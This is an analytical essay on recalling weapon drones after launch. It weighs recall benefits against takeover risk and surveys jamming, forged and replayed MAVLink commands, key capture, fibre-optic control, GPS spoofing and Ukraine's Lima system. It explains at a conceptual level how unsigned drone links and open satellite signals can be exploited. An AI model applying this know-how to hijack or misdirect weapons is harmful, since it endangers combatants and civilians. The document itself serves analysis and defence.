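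In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the University of Pennsylvania physicist Frankel (1990) argued that designers could solve the problem. Frankel wanted a way to stop a missile launched by accident or without permission. In his design, each missile holds a secret random number of 32 binary digits, and a control centre holds a copy. To destroy the missile, the centre sends the number by satellite. If the number matches, the missile or its warhead destroys itself.

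There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such numbers. A fast computer could try them all quickly, so the missile has to limit the number of attempts. If it accepts *n* attempts and there are *N* possible numbers, an enemy who guesses at random succeeds with probability *n*/*N*. With 100 attempts, that is about 1 in 43 million. An enemy who made 100 attempts against each of 1,000 missiles would have roughly a 1 in 43,000 chance of destroying at least one. Because the numbers are random, intercepting one would not help an enemy guess the others.

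Frankel worried more about someone stealing the codes than guessing them. He proposed changing the codes regularly, storing them in separate places and splitting each one so that a thief would need pieces from several centres. He admitted that these measures could not eliminate the risk. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

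Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. The control centre would send it after a launch that the president had authorised and did not intend to reverse, making a stolen destruct code useless. Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject recall on grounds of national security. Recall was still under discussion when Cole (2001) reported that the former senator Sam Nunn had proposed self-destruct devices for the nuclear missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries.

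Frankel's protection against guessing and theft would also work for a drone, and a modern design could use a longer code. His second code would not help much, because switching off the receiver would turn the drone back into a weapon with no link. Frankel mainly wanted to stop unauthorised launches, so he could accept making authorised ones irreversible. But the commander of a fixed-target drone needs to be able to recall an authorised launch if the target has changed or the coordinates were wrong.

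Frankel also expected that recall would most likely be needed when there was no all-out attack and communications were intact. But a drone's recall order has to get through during a war, often close to enemy jammers. A false recall matters much less for a drone than for a nuclear missile. If an enemy could disable a country's nuclear missiles in flight, it might no longer fear retaliation, whereas the owner of a falsely recalled drone loses one drone and misses one attack. A recalled drone still has to come down somewhere. For cruise missiles, Frankel suggested that the order could disarm the warhead and send the missile to an uninhabited place, such as an ocean. If that place were stored in the weapon before launch, nobody could use the recall message to choose a new target.

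### Weighing recalls against takeovers

Whether a full link makes wrongful strikes more or less common depends on three quantities: the share of targets that become unlawful to attack after launch (*c*), the chance that a recall works when the commander needs it (*r*), and the chance that an enemy takes over the weapon through its link and makes it hit something it should not (*t*). On average, the link prevents *c* × *r* wrongful strikes per launch and causes *t*, so by this measure it makes the weapon safer if *c* × *r* is greater than *t*.

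Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of targets become unlawful after launch, recall works half the time and an enemy takes over 0.1% of the weapons. Without a link, 100 launches lead to 3 wrongful strikes. With a link, recall prevents 1.5 of them and takeovers add 0.1, for a total of 1.6. Under heavy jamming, recall might work only 5% of the time, preventing 0.15 wrongful strikes per 100 launches and bringing the total with a link to 2.95. The link still reduces wrongful strikes, but by only one in 2,000 launches.

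The comparison treats all wrongful strikes as equally bad. A takeover may well be worse than a failed recall, since an enemy could direct the weapon at the attacker's own troops. In clear conditions, keeping the link is still the better choice unless a takeover does more than 15 times as much harm as an ordinary wrongful strike. Under jamming, that threshold falls to 1.5 times.

Nobody knows the value of *t*. Scharre warns against confidence in estimates of rare failures, citing the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. If *t* were that uncertain, takeovers would cause between 0.001 and 1 wrongful strike per 100 launches. In clear conditions, recall prevents 1.5 wrongful strikes per 100 launches, so the link would prevent more than it caused across that whole range. Under jamming,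 recall prevents 0.15, so whether the link made the weapon safer would depend on which estimate was right. *c* would also be hard to measure for weapons that send nothing back.

The 3% also depends on flight time. If targets change at a steady rate, totaling 3% over five and a half hours, about 0.002% change during a 12-second dive. Recall therefore matters much more for a long-range drone than for a small one that has already locked on to a truck, except when an earlier mistake becomes clear in the final seconds, as happened in Serbia.

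A link might also make people more willing to launch. Frankel considered whether a president who could abort missiles in flight might use them to "play chicken", and thought the history of the Cold War made this unlikely. A drone commander has less reason for restraint, and might launch at a doubtful target assuming someone can call the drone back. In the example, the link's advantage in clear conditions would disappear if the share of bad targets rose from 3% to 5.8%. Under jamming, it would disappear if the share rose to about 3.05%. A commander who relies on recall without knowing how well it works under jamming could easily do more harm than one who knows that every launch is final.

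If a receive-only link works as designed, an enemy cannot use it to cause a strike on a new target. This would eliminate the 0.1 wrongful strikes from takeovers, though false recalls would cause missed attacks. Recall would probably succeed less often than with a full link, because the commander could not see what the weapon saw.

### When every weapon has the same flaw

An average takeover rate of 0.1% can describe two different risks. In a force with 10,000 identical drones, it could mean that each drone has an independent 0.1% chance of takeover, so the enemy captures about 10 over the course of a war. It could also mean that there is a 0.1% chance the enemy finds a flaw in the software all the drones share. In that case, the enemy most likely captures none, but could capture every drone it can reach. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but most armies could tolerate losing 10 drones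 one at a time, while having hundreds redirected against their own side in one night could be a catastrophe.

Scharre thinks the second situation deserves more attention. He argues that identical systems are likely to share any software flaw, so if one can be hacked, the others probably can be too. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. He therefore wants militaries to consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do together if they failed. Vignard makes the same point about shared code. Using different software in different weapons would limit how far one flaw can spread, Vignard notes, but common standards make it easier for weapons to work together.

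The best argument for cutting the link is that a radio channel could let an enemy reach many weapons while they are in the air. But a fleet can also share flaws that have nothing to do with the link, such as a corrupted map file loaded onto every drone before launch. The force could stop launching once the first few drones went astray. Scharre notes that an operator can do this with the Harpy but may be unable to recall those already flying. A force launching about 165 drones a day, Russia's rate in December 2025, could have dozens in the air when it discovered the problem. It could still stop them if they had a recall receiver that worked independently of the corrupted data, but not if they had no link at all.

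## Can the radio link to a drone be taken over?

Keeping a radio link to recall a drone makes sense only if an enemy can't easily use it. News reports tend to call any interference with a drone's radio "hacking", which covers four acts of very different difficulty. An enemy can listen to the link, jam it, send the drone a forged command or replay a recorded one, or take full control of the drone.

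Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, list 40 attacks on civilian drones and 43 countermeasures. They rate passive eavesdropping as a threat only to secrecy and jamming as a threat only to use of the link. False commands are worse because the operator can no longer be sure whose orders the drone is following.

| Act | What the enemy needs | Effect on the drone | Main defence |
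|---|---|---|---|
| Listening in | A receiver within range | None | Encryption |
| Jamming | A strong enough transmitter | It loses contact and does whatever its program prescribes | Frequency hopping and directional antennas |
| Forging or replaying a command | A transmitter, the right message format and a way past any authentication | It carries out a false order | Authentication with a message counter |
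| Taking full control | A steady supply of false commands and a way to shut out the operator | It flies where the enemy steers it | Authentication and well-protected keys |

### Watching the Predator's video

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian-backed fighters in Iraq had been recording live video from American Predator drones. They used SkyGrabber, a $25.95 Russian program designed to capture music and films that other people were downloading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, US forces found the first recordings on a captured militant's laptop in December 2008 and found more in July 2009.

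A defence official said there was no evidence that the militants could jam the Predator's signals or take control of it, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. One reason to believe him is that the Predator's command link had always been encrypted and only the video was open, as the security expert Bruce Schneier explains in *Intercepting Predator Video*. The Journal's headline nevertheless used the word "hack", which led readers to imagine fighters commandeering Predators and their missiles, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* pointed out.

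Encryption depends on keys, the secret numbers that scramble and unscramble a message, and Schneier thinks managing them is the hard part. This was easy for the command link, which connected each aircraft to crews on American bases. But the video had to reach soldiers and allies of many nationalities, on many kinds of field terminal. A soldier without the right key would have lost the picture, perhaps during a fight. Schneier judged that leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision". IEEE Spectrum attributes the decision to the higher price and later deployment that encryption would have meant, and to the Pentagon's assumption that local adversaries would not know how to exploit the gap. *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (AFP, 2009) reports that the Pentagon had known about the gap since the 1990s.

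Schneier assumed that random video is of little use to someone who lacks the context. That is less true of a small attack drone, whose camera shows what it is about to hit. Both sides in Ukraine now watch each other's video. *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a claim by the device's makers that it lets Ukrainian drone operators see Russian feeds live. In July 2026 the Russian outlet News.ru repeated the exaggeration of 2009 when it announced, in *Российский оператор взломал украинский дрон*, that a Russian operator had hacked a Ukrainian drone. The war correspondent it quoted described only a soldier who could see what the drone's camera saw.

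### Why encryption does not stop jamming

Encryption hides a message's contents, but a jammer can drown the message out without reading it. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, an officer with the call sign Secret, who runs a Ukrainian electronic warfare unit, compares jamming to playing a second rapper over an Eminem song.

A jammer is usually closer to the drone than the operator is, which gives it an advantage. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is at distance *D* from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is at distance *d*, the jammer's signal arrives (*D*/*d*)² times stronger. With the operator 10 km away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger from 1 km and about 1,100 times stronger from 300 metres.

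Frequency hopping reduces this advantage. The operator's radio and the drone switch channels many times a second in a shared sequence. A jammer without the sequence has to spread its noise over every channel. With 100 channels, only a hundredth of the noise lands on the channel in use, which cancels the jammer's advantage at 1 km. At 300 metres the noise is still 11 times stronger than the signal, so the jammer can still succeed by moving closer. Encryption helps indirectly, because a secret key can generate a hopping sequence that outsiders cannot predict.

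In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) consider frequency hopping highly suitable for small drones because it is light and widely used, but warn that adaptive jammers can sense the hops and react to them. A directional antenna also helps, because it receives signals mainly from the operator's direction and picks up little noise from elsewhere. Sharifi and colleagues think the antenna arrays that can do this electronically are too large and use too much power for small drones. Larger weapons can carry them. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that in late 2024 Ukrainian forces found Chinese antennas of this kind in Russian weapons.

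Fakti.bg also gives two figures for how well jamming works. A Ukrainian officer claims that his side's equipment suppresses 70 to 95% of the radio-controlled drones detected in his sector. The manufacturer Phantom Defense says it detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and that about 7,500 of them, roughly 65%, were neutralised. Both sources have an interest in high numbers, and neither "suppressed" nor "neutralised" means that anyone took control of the drones.

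A jammer can still influence where a drone goes. Secret says that some Russian drones that lose their signal fly back to the last place where it was stable. His unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. Authentication would not prevent this, because the jammer does not forge any commands. The owner could program the drone to fly on without a signal, but would then lose the ability to recall it.

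### Forged and replayed commands

Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations in a format called MAVLink. Both versions send messages as plain text, Sharifi and colleagues note. The second version has an optional defence called message signing, a form of authentication. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains, the drone and the ground station hold the same secret key, 32 bytes long. For each message, the sender computes

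signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + timestamp)

where "+" means joining the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a number that nobody can practically predict without knowing the whole input. The sender attaches the signature, the drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key, and it discards the message if the results differ. The key itself never travels over the radio.

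A 48-bit signature has about 281 trillion possible values. An enemy who sent 1,000 guesses a second during an hour's flight would have about a 1 in 78 million chance of getting one forged command through. If the key is weak, the enemy would do better to try to guess it from recorded messages. MAVLink lets users generate a key from a phrase they type in, which makes the key only as hard to guess as the phrase.

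The timestamp prevents replay. Suppose a commander recalls a drone on Monday and the enemy records the signed message. Without a timestamp, the enemy could play the recording on Tuesday and call off another strike. Encryption alone would not prevent this, because the drone could decrypt the recording again. Frankel's destruct code for nuclear missiles did not need this protection because a missile can be destroyed only once. A drone may receive thousands of commands, so MAVLink's timestamp also works as a message counter. Each message on a link must carry a later time than the one before it, and the drone also rejects any message more than a minute behind its own clock. These checks work only if the drone keeps track of time. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source flight program, notes that the stored time usually reverts to an old value when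 someone removes the battery.

PX4 has signing built in but leaves it off by default. Even if a user turns it on, the drone accepts every message until someone loads a key. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, reports that anyone who can reach an unsigned link can send the drone any message, including one that gives direct access to its computer. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, repeats PX4's advice to turn on signing for every link except USB cables.

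The score reflects how easy and how damaging an attack would be, not how often attacks happen. CISA's assessment at the time of publication listed no known exploitation, according to GCVE (2026), another catalogue. That is not very reassuring, since Sharifi and colleagues report that attacks on small drones rarely appear in public databases.

They also report that few operators use signing, and attribute this to limited hardware and performance. Those limits are a better reason to leave out full encryption, which can add delay and drain the battery, than to leave out signing. A signature adds 13 bytes to each message, so at 50 messages a second it adds 650 bytes a second, a tiny fraction of what a video feed uses. Compatibility with older equipment and signing being off by default may be bigger obstacles.

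Much of this evidence comes from civilian drones. Rout and Kumar studied only models that anyone can buy. Sharifi and colleagues cite tests at a drone competition sponsored by the arms company BAE Systems, where testers compromised two unencrypted consumer models, sometimes with forged control messages. A military drone with the same parts and default settings would have the same weakness, but nobody has published how many are built that way.

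### From a false command to full control

An enemy who gets a drone to accept one false command may be able to crash it or send it home. To fly it to a new target, the enemy has to keep sending commands, see where the drone is going and stop the real operator from overriding them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025), an in-depth review of 547 papers, describes one way to take over a drone. The attacker uses jamming to break the drone's pairing with its controller, then pairs their own controller with the drone.

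An attacker can take over the link only if the drone will pair with an unknown controller, as some early hobby drones would. In 2013 the American programmer Samy Kamkar published a design for a drone that sought out Parrot quadcopters and took them over through Wi-Fi. This was possible because the Parrots used neither encryption nor authentication.

Evidence from combat is weaker. Secret says his unit gives Russian drones "false commands while pretending to be the original operator". He is a serving officer with first-hand knowledge, so his account is worth more than a manufacturer's advertisement, but he is still describing his own side's success. A false command also may not give full control of the drone. The other recent claims, from the makers of the Ukrainian receiver, Phantom Defense and the Russian correspondent, are about watching or stopping drones. Iran's capture of an American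 RQ-170 in 2011 is the case most often cited as a takeover, but it is usually attributed to false navigation signals rather than forged commands.

### What a captured drone gives away

Authentication protects a drone only while the key stays secret. On a drone running PX4, the key is stored on a removable memory card, and anyone who has the card can read it, according to PX4's documentation. Enemies often capture drones. Of the sorties Jajcay's team flew, 57% failed, and some of those drones must have come down intact.

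The damage from a captured key depends on how many drones share it. Suppose each drone lost intact has a 1% chance of giving the enemy a readable key. If the whole force uses one key, the chance that the enemy obtains it after *m* such losses is 1 − 0.99^*m*, which is 63% after 100 losses and over 99% after 500. Once the enemy has the key, it can sign commands to every drone in the force. If each drone has its own key, a key taken from a lost drone works only on that drone.

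Giving each drone its own key takes some work, because PX4 accepts a new key only through a USB cable. At a minute per drone, loading keys onto the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built in 2024 would have taken about 33,000 hours, a year's work for fewer than 20 people. The bigger problem is at the front, where a pilot has to be able to take any drone out of the crate and fly it, so the unit's ground station needs the keys to all of them. That makes the ground station a much more valuable target than any one drone, because an enemy who captures it or infects it with malware can send validly signed false orders to every drone whose key it holds.

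Several measures limit the damage from losing a drone or ground station. Sharifi and colleagues describe a scheme that derives a drone's identity from tiny physical differences between chips, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot copy its credentials. Commanders can also cancel the keys of a lost ground station if they learn of the loss in time and can still reach the drones. A single-use drone needs its key for only one flight, so the key can expire the same day.

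### Control by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of thin glass fibre as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light. The link sends no radio signal for an enemy to intercept and has no radio receiver to jam or deceive. An enemy would have to get hold of the cable or the ground station to send a false command.

With a fibre link, the pilot also keeps a live picture and can break off the attack until the last moment. The chance of a successful recall stays high and the chance of a takeover is close to zero, a combination that no radio link matches.

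Fibre-optic control limits a drone's range, payload and agility. Fakti.bg says that fibre makes drones slower and less manoeuvrable. A drone can go no further than its cable, and every extra kilometre of fibre adds weight that could have gone to the battery or the warhead. To illustrate with round figures, if a drone can lift 3 kg and a 10 km spool weighs 1.5 kg, half its capacity is left for the warhead, while a 20 km spool would leave none. The fibre can also snag on trees or break, and an enemy who finds it may be able to follow it back towards the pilot.

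Fibre therefore can't be used for an attack on a fuel depot 1,000 km away, and recall matters most on such long flights. At 60 km/h, a 10 km flight takes only ten minutes, so the cable's main benefit is a clear view of the target before impact. Laser links are also difficult to jam, but according to Fakti.bg they work only over short distances and in good weather.

### How far a radio link can be trusted

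A well-built radio link should be very hard to take over but will remain fairly easy to block. If the drone has its own key, authenticates every command and rejects old ones, an enemy has almost no chance of guessing a valid command. This holds even if the signal passes through someone else's satellite or mobile network, because the operator can hold back messages but cannot forge them. An enemy would need more than a transmitter to take over the drone, such as a stolen key, a compromised ground station or a mistake in the software that checks signatures. No formula gives the probability of these failures, so the takeover rate is uncertain even for a good link.

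An attacker may need only a transmitter and the right software to take over a cheap drone with an unsigned link. In the earlier example, under heavy jamming, the link prevented 0.15 wrongful strikes per 100 launches, so it would do more harm than good if the enemy redirected more than 0.15% of the drones onto the wrong target. An enemy who can command any drone within range could plausibly exceed that, although many attackers would crash the drone instead, which is easier and safer than aiming it at someone else. Cutting the link after launch makes the most sense in this situation. However, turning on signing and loading a separate key into each drone would remove most of the danger, and the commander could still call off the attack whenever the signal got through.

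## Can false navigation signals send a weapon elsewhere?

A drone that rejects every forged command, or has no command link, usually still has a receiver for satellite navigation. Civilians and most cheap drones use open signals whose format is public, so an enemy can imitate these signals and lead a drone away from its target without sending it a command. Russia and Ukraine both do this on a large scale. Drones bound for Russian ports have ended up in NATO countries, and Ukraine claims to have diverted thousands of drones and dozens of missiles from its cities.

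### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time. A receiver measures how late the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. One microsecond of delay corresponds to 300 metres. The receiver's own clock is not accurate enough for this, so its error is a fourth unknown alongside the three coordinates of position. For each satellite,

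measured distance = |*p* − *s*| + *c* × *e*

where *p* is the receiver's position, *s* the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *e* the clock error. Four unknowns require four equations, which is why a receiver needs at least four satellites in view.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, and their signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. *Jamming JDAM*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a 10-kilowatt Russian jammer with a range of up to 30 km. By RUSI's figures for how radio signals weaken, a receiver 30 km away would get noise more than ten million times as strong as the GPS signal.

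A spoofer sends false satellite signals instead of noise. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told The Telegraph it is easy to write software that broadcasts plausible fakes of the open signals. Russian operators typically jam the drone's receiver first, so that it loses the real satellites. The receiver then searches for others and locks on to the false signals because they are the strongest.

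One transmitter can imitate a set of satellites. Its signals all travel the same distance to the receiver, so they arrive equally late, and the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock. Every receiver in range therefore calculates the same false position, wherever it is. This would explain why phones across Kyiv sometimes all show their location as Peru.

### What a false position does to a weapon

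A false position puts a drone on the wrong line, and the same error carries over to the place where its flight ends. Let *p* be the drone's true position, *T* its target and *d* the false shift. The receiver reports *p* + *d*, and the drone attacks when the reported position matches the target:

*p* + *d* = *T*, so *p* = *T* − *d*

If false signals shift a drone's calculated position 5 km east, the drone comes down 5 km west of its target, though its log would show that it reached the target exactly.

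To send the drone to a chosen place *H*, a defender must shift its measured position by *T* − *H*, which requires knowing the target *T*. The defender can often guess the target, since a drone approaching an oil port is probably aimed at the port. But if the guess is wrong, the drone misses *H* by the same distance and in the same direction. If the real target is 3 km north of the guessed one, the drone comes down 3 km north of *H*.

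To keep the shift constant, the enemy also has to track the drone and move the false position along with it. Broadcasting one fixed position to every drone in range is easier. If a drone accepts a false position east of its target, it turns west. Its reported position does not change, so it keeps flying west until it leaves the transmitter's range, runs out of fuel or hits something. A fixed false position can drive drones away from a port, but it gives the enemy little control over where they end up.

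In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin showed that false civilian GPS signals can move an aircraft. At White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, they sent false signals from several hundred metres away to a small hovering helicopter drone, whose navigation system then showed it climbing. The autopilot made the drone descend to correct the apparent climb, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The test was much easier than an attack in war because the drone was nearby and the team knew exactly where it was.

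In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone that it claimed to have captured. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's command link, which made it switch to autopilot, then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Outside experts also doubted the Iranian account, partly because they expected a military drone to use encrypted GPS signals and inertial navigation. The drone might have looked much the same if it had lost its link and glided down by itself, and neither government has released data that would show what happened.

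### Flying on without satellites

When a weapon loses its satellite signals, it usually falls back on inertial navigation, in which small sensor errors build up. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, known as its bias. The computer adds up acceleration to get speed, so after a time *t* its speed is wrong by *bt*. It then adds up speed to get position, which is wrong by

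½*bt*²

With a bias of 0.0098 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten. (The formula holds only for short flights. On longer ones, the computer's correction for gravity limits this error, while errors from the gyroscopes continue to grow.)

Jamming does little harm to a weapon with a short flight. JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, steers the bomb to within about 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it, according to RUSI. In Missile Matters' *Can Ukraine Jam Russian Ballistic Missiles?*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann cites an estimate for the 9M720, a Russian ballistic missile that flies for only a few minutes. Even in the worst case, half of the missiles that travel 300 km on inertial navigation alone should land within 200 metres of the aim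 point.

Politico reported much worse drift, around 2 km for every 100 km travelled, a figure that Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* repeats. That would be 6 km over 300 km, 30 times Hoffmann's estimate. Speed accounts for part of the gap. With the bias in the example, a cruise missile flying at 800 km/h would cover 133 km in ten minutes and be off by 1.3 km per 100 km, while a drone flying at 180 km/h would cover 30 km and be off by nearly 6 km per 100 km. Politico's figure lies between the two and is best treated as a rough average for different weapons. Drift of that size is easily enough to make a drone miss a fuel depot.

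Hoffmann points out that a jammer has to block satellite signals until late in the flight, because a single good satellite position removes the drone's accumulated navigation error. If the drone gets its signal back a minute before impact, an hour of drift may no longer matter.

Inertial navigation gives less protection against spoofing. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* reports that Russian long-range weapons can also navigate by tracking their own movement or scanning the ground, but default to satellite navigation whenever it is available. If the software accepts a false satellite position, it adjusts a sound inertial estimate to match. Inertial navigation therefore helps only if the software recognises that the satellite signal is false.

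### Defences and their weaknesses

Real satellite signals come from many points in the sky, while false ones usually come from a few transmitters on the ground. A receiver needs several antennas to detect this difference, because it works out a signal's direction from the slightly different times at which the signal reaches each antenna. It can then combine the antennas' outputs so that anything arriving from a suspect direction cancels out. This also blocks any real satellite in that direction, but the receiver usually has more than the four satellites it needs in view.

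In principle, an array of *N* antennas can block *N* − 1 directions, so a defender can defeat it by transmitting from at least *N* directions. At the end of 2024, the Ukrainian electronic warfare unit Night Watch found Chinese-made arrays in Russian drones and missiles. As the unit adapted, Russia increased the number of antennas per array from 4 to 8, then 16 and now 32, according to Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a Wall Street Journal report. Chinese developers also wrote software that let an array cope with more transmitters than it had antennas, the Kyiv Independent reports. Night Watch's commander, call sign Alchemist, says his unit overcame this by preventing the arrays from working out where the false signals came from. Faragher, however, thinks that arrays are very expensive now but could make Russian electronic warfare useless once prices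 fall.

Military GPS receivers can also be set to accept only an encrypted signal, which an enemy cannot generate without the key. Galileo, the European system, now adds a digital signature to the data in its open signal, so even civilian receivers can check where the data came from. Neither measure stops noise from drowning out the signal.

An enemy can also record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it at higher power. The signature or encryption will still be valid, but the signal will arrive late. A drone can reject a replayed command because it arrives seconds or minutes after the original, but a replayed navigation signal can do harm with a delay of a few microseconds. Each microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite, and an ordinary receiver's clock may not be accurate enough to detect such a short delay.

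The weapon can also compare its sensors with one another. If its satellite position jumps 5 km in one second, the accelerometer readings will show that it didn't move that far. But after ten minutes without satellite navigation, a drone's own estimate of its position might be off by, for example, 1.8 km. If a satellite position then appears 1 km from that estimate, it could be a correction or a false signal, and the accelerometer data can't distinguish the two.

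An enemy can exploit this uncertainty by shifting the reported position slowly. At 5 metres per second, the shift reaches 5 km in less than 17 minutes, and the software might treat the difference as the effect of an 18 km/h wind. The enemy has to keep up the deception the whole time, though, and a drone flying at 180 km/h covers 50 km in that time.

Another radio system can provide an independent check. Russia's Chayka network uses strong signals from ground transmitters, which are much harder to jam or spoof than satellite signals, according to RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026). RNTF is an American foundation that campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation. It says both sides use Chayka for some purposes, but Russia does not seem to have adapted all its advanced weapons to it.

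Scene matching needs no radio signals, but the further the drone may have drifted, the larger the area of its stored images it has to search. If it could be 2 km off in any direction, it has to search a square 4 km on a side, or 16 square kilometres. If it could be 20 km off, it has to search 1,600 square kilometres, where many fields and villages look alike. Scene matching therefore works best when the drone can do it often, before it drifts far.

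Navigation by camera and terrain matching fails over open water, and fog, snow or darkness can make the ground hard to recognise. UNIAN reports that Ukrainian drones using this method can hit targets almost 500 km away. But Vito Tomasi, a managing director at the German drone maker Quantum Systems, told The Wall Street Journal that artificial intelligence still needs to improve before drones can reliably navigate long distances over land on their own. An enemy may also try to deceive the camera, which is more dangerous if the weapon also uses the camera to choose its target.

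### Ukraine's Lima system

Lima is a network of Ukrainian ground stations that jam and spoof satellite navigation. Cascade Systems makes it and Night Watch operates it. Each station costs up to about €58,000 and a large city needs 30 to 100 of them, according to UNIAN's summary of Politico's report. Cascade puts the cost of protecting a large city at about €5 million, roughly the price of one Patriot interceptor missile.

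Ukraine's Lima system can almost certainly deceive civilian receivers. RNTF reports that two New York Times reporters were following a car near Kyiv in November 2026 when its navigation system placed it in Lima, Peru, 7,628 miles away. Ukraine does not run the system all the time because civilians also depend on satellite navigation. Mint describes a soldier switching on a group of six antennas after an alert for ballistic missiles.

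The effect of a false position in Peru on a weapon is less clear. If a drone's software accepted the position, the drone would head north-east, the direction from Peru to Kyiv. More likely, the software would reject a jump of 12,000 km and fall back on inertial navigation, so the false position would have much the same effect as jamming. A smaller shift is more useful for diverting a weapon. Alchemist told Politico that the Lima system also shifts coordinates by several kilometres, so that missiles fall in fields instead of hitting their targets.

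He also describes a third technique, which he calls a cyberattack. A receiver has to download technical data from the satellites, and Lima supplies false data that the receiver keeps using long after it leaves the area. This changes the data the weapon uses to find its position, but not its target or orders. If it works as he says, a weapon could stay lost even after it flew back into range of genuine signals.

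Cascade says Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026. Russia launched about 5,100 attack drones in December 2025. At that pace, Lima would have diverted about two-thirds of the drones launched that quarter, which seems high for a system that does not cover the whole country. Russia may have launched more drones in those months, and Cascade may also count drones that lost their satellite signal and were later shot down.

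The claims about the Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, are more surprising and less consistent. Petriv's *Ukraine’s EW System Beats Back Russia’s Kinzhal Missiles* gives an early figure. Later figures appear in Interfax-Ukraine's *Lima EW system diverts 26 Russian Kinzhal missiles since start of year* (2026), in the Kyiv Independent, and in UA.News' *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Unit "Lima" Jams GPS Signals*, which summarises the New York Times article.

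| When | Who made the claim | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Lima's operators | Around a dozen Kinzhals disrupted or diverted in recent weeks | Petriv |
| April 2026 | Cascade Systems | 58 neutralised in total, 26 of them in January to March 2026 | Interfax-Ukraine |
| April 2026 | Alchemist | 58 of 59 suppressed, one landed | Kyiv Independent |
| November 2026 | Alchemist | Of 62 launched into the area covered by Lima Quant, the newest version, 33 exploded in mid-air and the rest missed | UA.News |

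The April and November figures are hard to reconcile. In April Alchemist said one missile had got through, but the November figure was zero. The total rose by only three in about seven months, after rising by 26 in the first quarter. Russia may have stopped firing Kinzhals at protected areas, or the later count may leave out places that had only the older version of Lima. TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors* notes that the New York Times visited the operators but could not independently confirm the figures. Maksym Skoretsky, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, confirmed the figure of 58 out of 59, but he represents the same armed forces.

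It is also unclear whether Lima caused the mid-air explosions. Journalist Dylan Malyasov, quoted by EurAsian Times, says video of one missile shows a part falling off. He attributes this to a defect, arguing that electronic warfare cannot damage an airframe. Night Watch officers told The Wall Street Journal that a false position had made one Kinzhal turn so sharply that its own speed tore it apart. Electronic warfare could in principle break up a missile this way, but the officers' account does not show that it did. It would help to know how often Kinzhals break up where Lima is not operating, but the claims do not include that figure. Ukraine won't say how many missile losses it attributes to electronic warfare and how many to failures in flight, and Mint reports that the two can be hard to tell apart.

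Evidence from the Russian side supports a more modest effect. According to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, a Russian military blogger published satellite images of recent craters showing that Kinzhals had missed by up to 144 metres. Their makers claim that half should land within 10 metres of their target. A reposted article is weak evidence, but a Russian blogger had little reason to exaggerate the effect of a Ukrainian system. A miss of 144 metres also roughly fits Hoffmann's estimate for inertial navigation, so jamming could have caused it without any false signals. Alchemist says recent Iskander missiles, closely related to the Kinzhal, have missed by 100 metres to more than a kilometre. The larger misses would be harder to explain by jamming alone.

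Hoffmann thinks jamming ballistic missiles is feasible but very demanding. The jammer has to aim steeply upwards, start before the missile finishes the middle part of its flight, and continue long enough for drift to build up. He could not tell from open sources whether Ukraine had such a system. The available evidence makes it plausible that Lima reduces the Kinzhal's accuracy, but does not establish that it stops nearly every missile.

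Skoretsky told Politico that a diverted weapon can do more damage on the ground than the debris of one that air defences have shot down. Mint reports that interference can unintentionally send a weapon into a civilian area. By Alchemist's own account, one of two Oreshnik ballistic missiles in a May 2026 attack hit a garage far from any military site. Lima's operators would prefer diverted missiles to land in open fields, but they can hardly choose where a missile lands unless they know its target and path.

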